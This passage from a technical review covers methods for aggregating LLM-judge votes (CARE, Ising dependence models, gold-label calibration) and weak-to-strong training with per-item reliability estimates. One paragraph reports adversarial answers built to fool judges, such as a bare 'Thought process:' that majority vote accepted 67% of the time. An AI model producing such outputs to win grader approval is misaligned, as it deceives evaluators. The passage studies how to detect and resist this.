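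This choice fails if a shared preference for a certain style influences the judges more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the quality factor then. Their proof also assumes that the judges' links to quality are orthogonal to their links to each confounder. If quality raises every judge's score, an orthogonal confounder must raise some scores and lower others. A preference for long answers that all the judges share violates this assumption, though the proof allows small violations.

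CARE-Tensor handles yes-or-no labels and preferences. Its simplest form has two hidden variables, one for whether the answer is good and one for whether the confounder is present. Each judge has a separate average score for each of the four combinations of these variables. The method uses S to find three groups of judges whose scores are independent across groups once both hidden variables are fixed, then recovers the averages from products of the groups' scores. This extends the triplet idea from three single judges to three groups.

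Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks, using 11 to 20 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six tasks with numerical scores. The 26.8% error reduction that the paper highlights is relative to majority vote on one task. Relative to the best alternative on each task, CARE-SVD reduced error by 3% to 25%, with an average of about 10%. On the six classification and preference tasks, CARE-Tensor beat the best alternative five times, and its average gain over all six was 3.5 percentage points. CARE-SVD was less reliable on these six tasks. On one of them it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for majority vote.

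In another test, the answers were tricks known to fool judges. When the whole answer was "Thought process:", majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. All the answers were wrong, so the test didn't measure how many correct answers CARE-Tensor would reject.

CARE-SVD gives each judge one weight for all items. CARE-Tensor allows a judge to separate good answers from bad ones well when the confounder is absent and poorly when it is present. As in EBCC, only the votes, not the text, determine which case applies to an item. Zhao and colleagues compared the inferred confounders with features of the text afterwards. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of about 0.49 with length. On a safety dataset, the strongest correlation with any feature they tested was about 0.12.

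### Direct links between judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* models the dependence between each pair of judges. With votes vⱼ coded 0 and 1, the probability of a set of votes given the true label y is

Pr(votes | y) = (1/Z) · exp[ Σ hⱼ(y)·vⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ(y)·vⱼ·vₖ ],

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ(y) controls how readily judge j votes 1. A positive Wⱼₖ(y) makes judges j and k more likely to vote 1 together, and a negative one makes this less likely.

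If the pairwise links between judges are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant judges. If the links differ between classes, whether two judges agree is also evidence about the class, so the log-odds include products of votes as well.

In one of the paper's examples, judges 1 and 3 agree 93% of the time and are usually wrong. Suppose judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1. A model that has each judge's correct error rates but assumes independence gives the positive label a probability of 0.968, when the correct probability is 0.038. This vote pattern occurs on only about 0.25% of items. Across all patterns, assuming independence raises the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%.

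The experiments used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. All the methods learned from the judges' votes, without gold labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Ising, same links for both classes | Ising, links differ by class |
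|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

The most flexible model beat the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points on every task, without using the text. Its parameters vary by judge and class but not by item.

The Ising model with class-dependent links also needs more judges. Three judges produce seven independent vote frequencies, which equals the number of unknowns if errors are independent and error rates differ by class. The Ising model has 13 unknowns for three judges. It takes five judges for the number of frequencies to match the number of unknowns, at 31 each, and even then a unique solution isn't guaranteed. The usual minimum of three therefore applies only to judges with independent errors.

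As in the two-region example, some of the dependence between judges may arise because their reliability varies with the item. If several judges miss sarcasm, for example, an Ising model can reduce the resulting overconfidence, but it can't identify the sarcastic comments.

### Spending a small budget of gold labels

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compares two ways of using gold labels with a large panel of judges. A developer can use the labels to keep only the most accurate judges, or keep every judge and use the labels to calibrate the combined probability. The comparison used four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two responses, with panels of 38 to 174 judges.

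Both approaches first give each judge the weight log[(c + 1)/(w + 1)], where c and w are its numbers of correct and wrong votes on the labeled items. A judge with 60 correct votes out of 75 gets a weight of 1.34. A judge with 25 correct gets −0.67, so its votes count as evidence against the labels it chose. Both approaches then adjust the combined probability with a three-parameter curve, also fitted to gold labels.

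When each judge has one accuracy, a small set of labeled items is enough to estimate it for the whole panel, because every judge votes on the same items. With 75 labels, the standard error for a judge with 80% accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points, however many judges there are. Estimating a separate accuracy for each of five topics would leave 15 labels per topic and a standard error of about 10 points. Reducing the error to 4.6 points for each topic would take 375 labels.

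Li reports that keeping the full panel is usually better than keeping only the most accurate judges. On the RewardBench benchmark, the calibrated full panel reached a log-loss of 0.01 with 75 gold labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300 to reach the same loss. On RewardBench 2, with half of the 1,865 comparisons used as gold labels, the full panel's log-loss was 0.006, against 0.013 for the top five.

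These losses are implausibly low. On JudgeBench, the calibrated full panel had a log-loss of 0.016. An item adds at least 0.69 to the total if the correct answer has a probability below one half, so the panel could have been wrong on at most 2.3% of items. Before calibration, the same panel was right on only 73.9% of items. The calibration curve uses only the combined probability, so it adds no information about individual items. Most likely, almost all the correct answers have the same code, such as "first response", which the curve can learn to predict regardless of the judges' verdicts. If so, the calibrated results are poor evidence about the value of keeping weak judges.

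The results before calibration don't have this problem, and selection did better in them. The three most accurate judges were right on 80.3% of JudgeBench items, against 73.9% for the full panel, and on 95.7% of RewardBench items, against 93.6%. The full panel's log-loss on JudgeBench was 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from giving every answer a probability of one half. A natural explanation is that dozens of related judges were counted as independent evidence. A large panel clearly needs calibration, but it is unclear from these experiments whether a calibrated large panel beats a small one.

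Li's method can also include features of the item, such as its topic, by adding a separate term to the combined log-odds. This term can make one answer more probable on a given topic, but it doesn't change the judges' relative weights, so reliability still varies only by judge.

The choice of items for gold labeling also matters. Besides its main classifier, *IFRS Compliance Verification* tested a method that estimates from the votes how overconfident each judge is. Adding up to 1,000 human labels left the method's weighted F1 at about 0.67, and adding 5,000 lowered it to 0.51. All these labels came from items on which the judges disagreed. Such items are unusually hard, so they make a judge look more overconfident than it is on the whole dataset. The study recommends labeling a random sample that includes items on which the judges agree.

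### Training a stronger model on selected labels

Researchers use weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels, to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 add a reliability estimate for each item, though they differ in what they estimate.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to programmatic weak supervision. It trains a model to grade individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Six sources label each step, and their majority vote is the training label. Three of the sources are Qwen3-32B with different prompts. The other three are smaller Qwen3 models. Each continues the reasoning from that step several times and labels the step correct if most of its continuations reach the known final answer.

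Each step then gets two scores. The first is 1 minus the variance of its six labels, so it is 1 when all the sources agree and 0.75 when they split evenly. The second is the average of the first score over the 20 most similar steps in an embedding space. Chan and colleagues select training examples so that the four combinations of high and low scores are about equally common.

On a cell type absent from training, 100,000 selected examples gave an F1 of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000. When another model generated the reasoning, the selected sets scored 68.4 and 69.7, below the full set's 70.6. Selection therefore used much less data but did not consistently improve F1. Both reliability scores measure agreement, so an error shared by the Qwen models would be rated reliable on both. The study has no expert labels of the reasoning steps with which to detect such errors.

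Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train an estimator on gold labels from other datasets to predict the probability that the student already knows the answer. If the probability is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the teacher's label, mixed with a small contribution from the labels of similar questions.

With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, both from 2023, the method raised accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training by about 2.5 points on each of three tasks. It beat the best alternative training method by 0.1 to 1.0 points. When Lang and colleagues removed each component in turn, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.5 points without the estimator and by 0.3 to 0.7 points without the mixing with similar questions. The estimator shows where the student doesn't need the teacher, but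 a low value doesn't mean the teacher is right.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust network estimates whether the teacher is right, and they used it to choose which of the teacher's labels the student should learn from. The table gives the student's average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The teachers were small models from the same families, with accuracies of 43.1% for OLMo2 and 52.6% for Qwen3.

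| Student | No training | Random teacher labels | Labels on which two teachers agree | Most trusted labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The most trusted labels worked about as well as the same number of gold labels, and better than labels chosen by agreement between two teachers. This is the clearest evidence that item-level reliability estimates can improve weak-to-strong training, though learning those estimates required gold labels from a related dataset.

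The student's accuracy is only an indirect test of those estimates, because selection also changes which items the student is trained on. On chess puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.1% when trained on the most trusted labels and 39.9% when trained on gold labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the gold ones, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

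They also show how a small gold-labeled sample from the new task can set a trust threshold for a single teacher. If n labeled examples are above the threshold and a share r of their teacher labels is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above the threshold is at most

r + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 500 examples, an observed error rate of 4% and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error rate is about 9.5%. In the reported test, setting the limit at 10% kept 16.1% of the teacher's labels, and the actual error rate stayed below the limit. The formula holds for a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds requires a correction. It also covers only the average over all the labels kept. To check one topic with 20 labeled examples above the threshold, a user would have to add 27 percentage points to the observed error rate.
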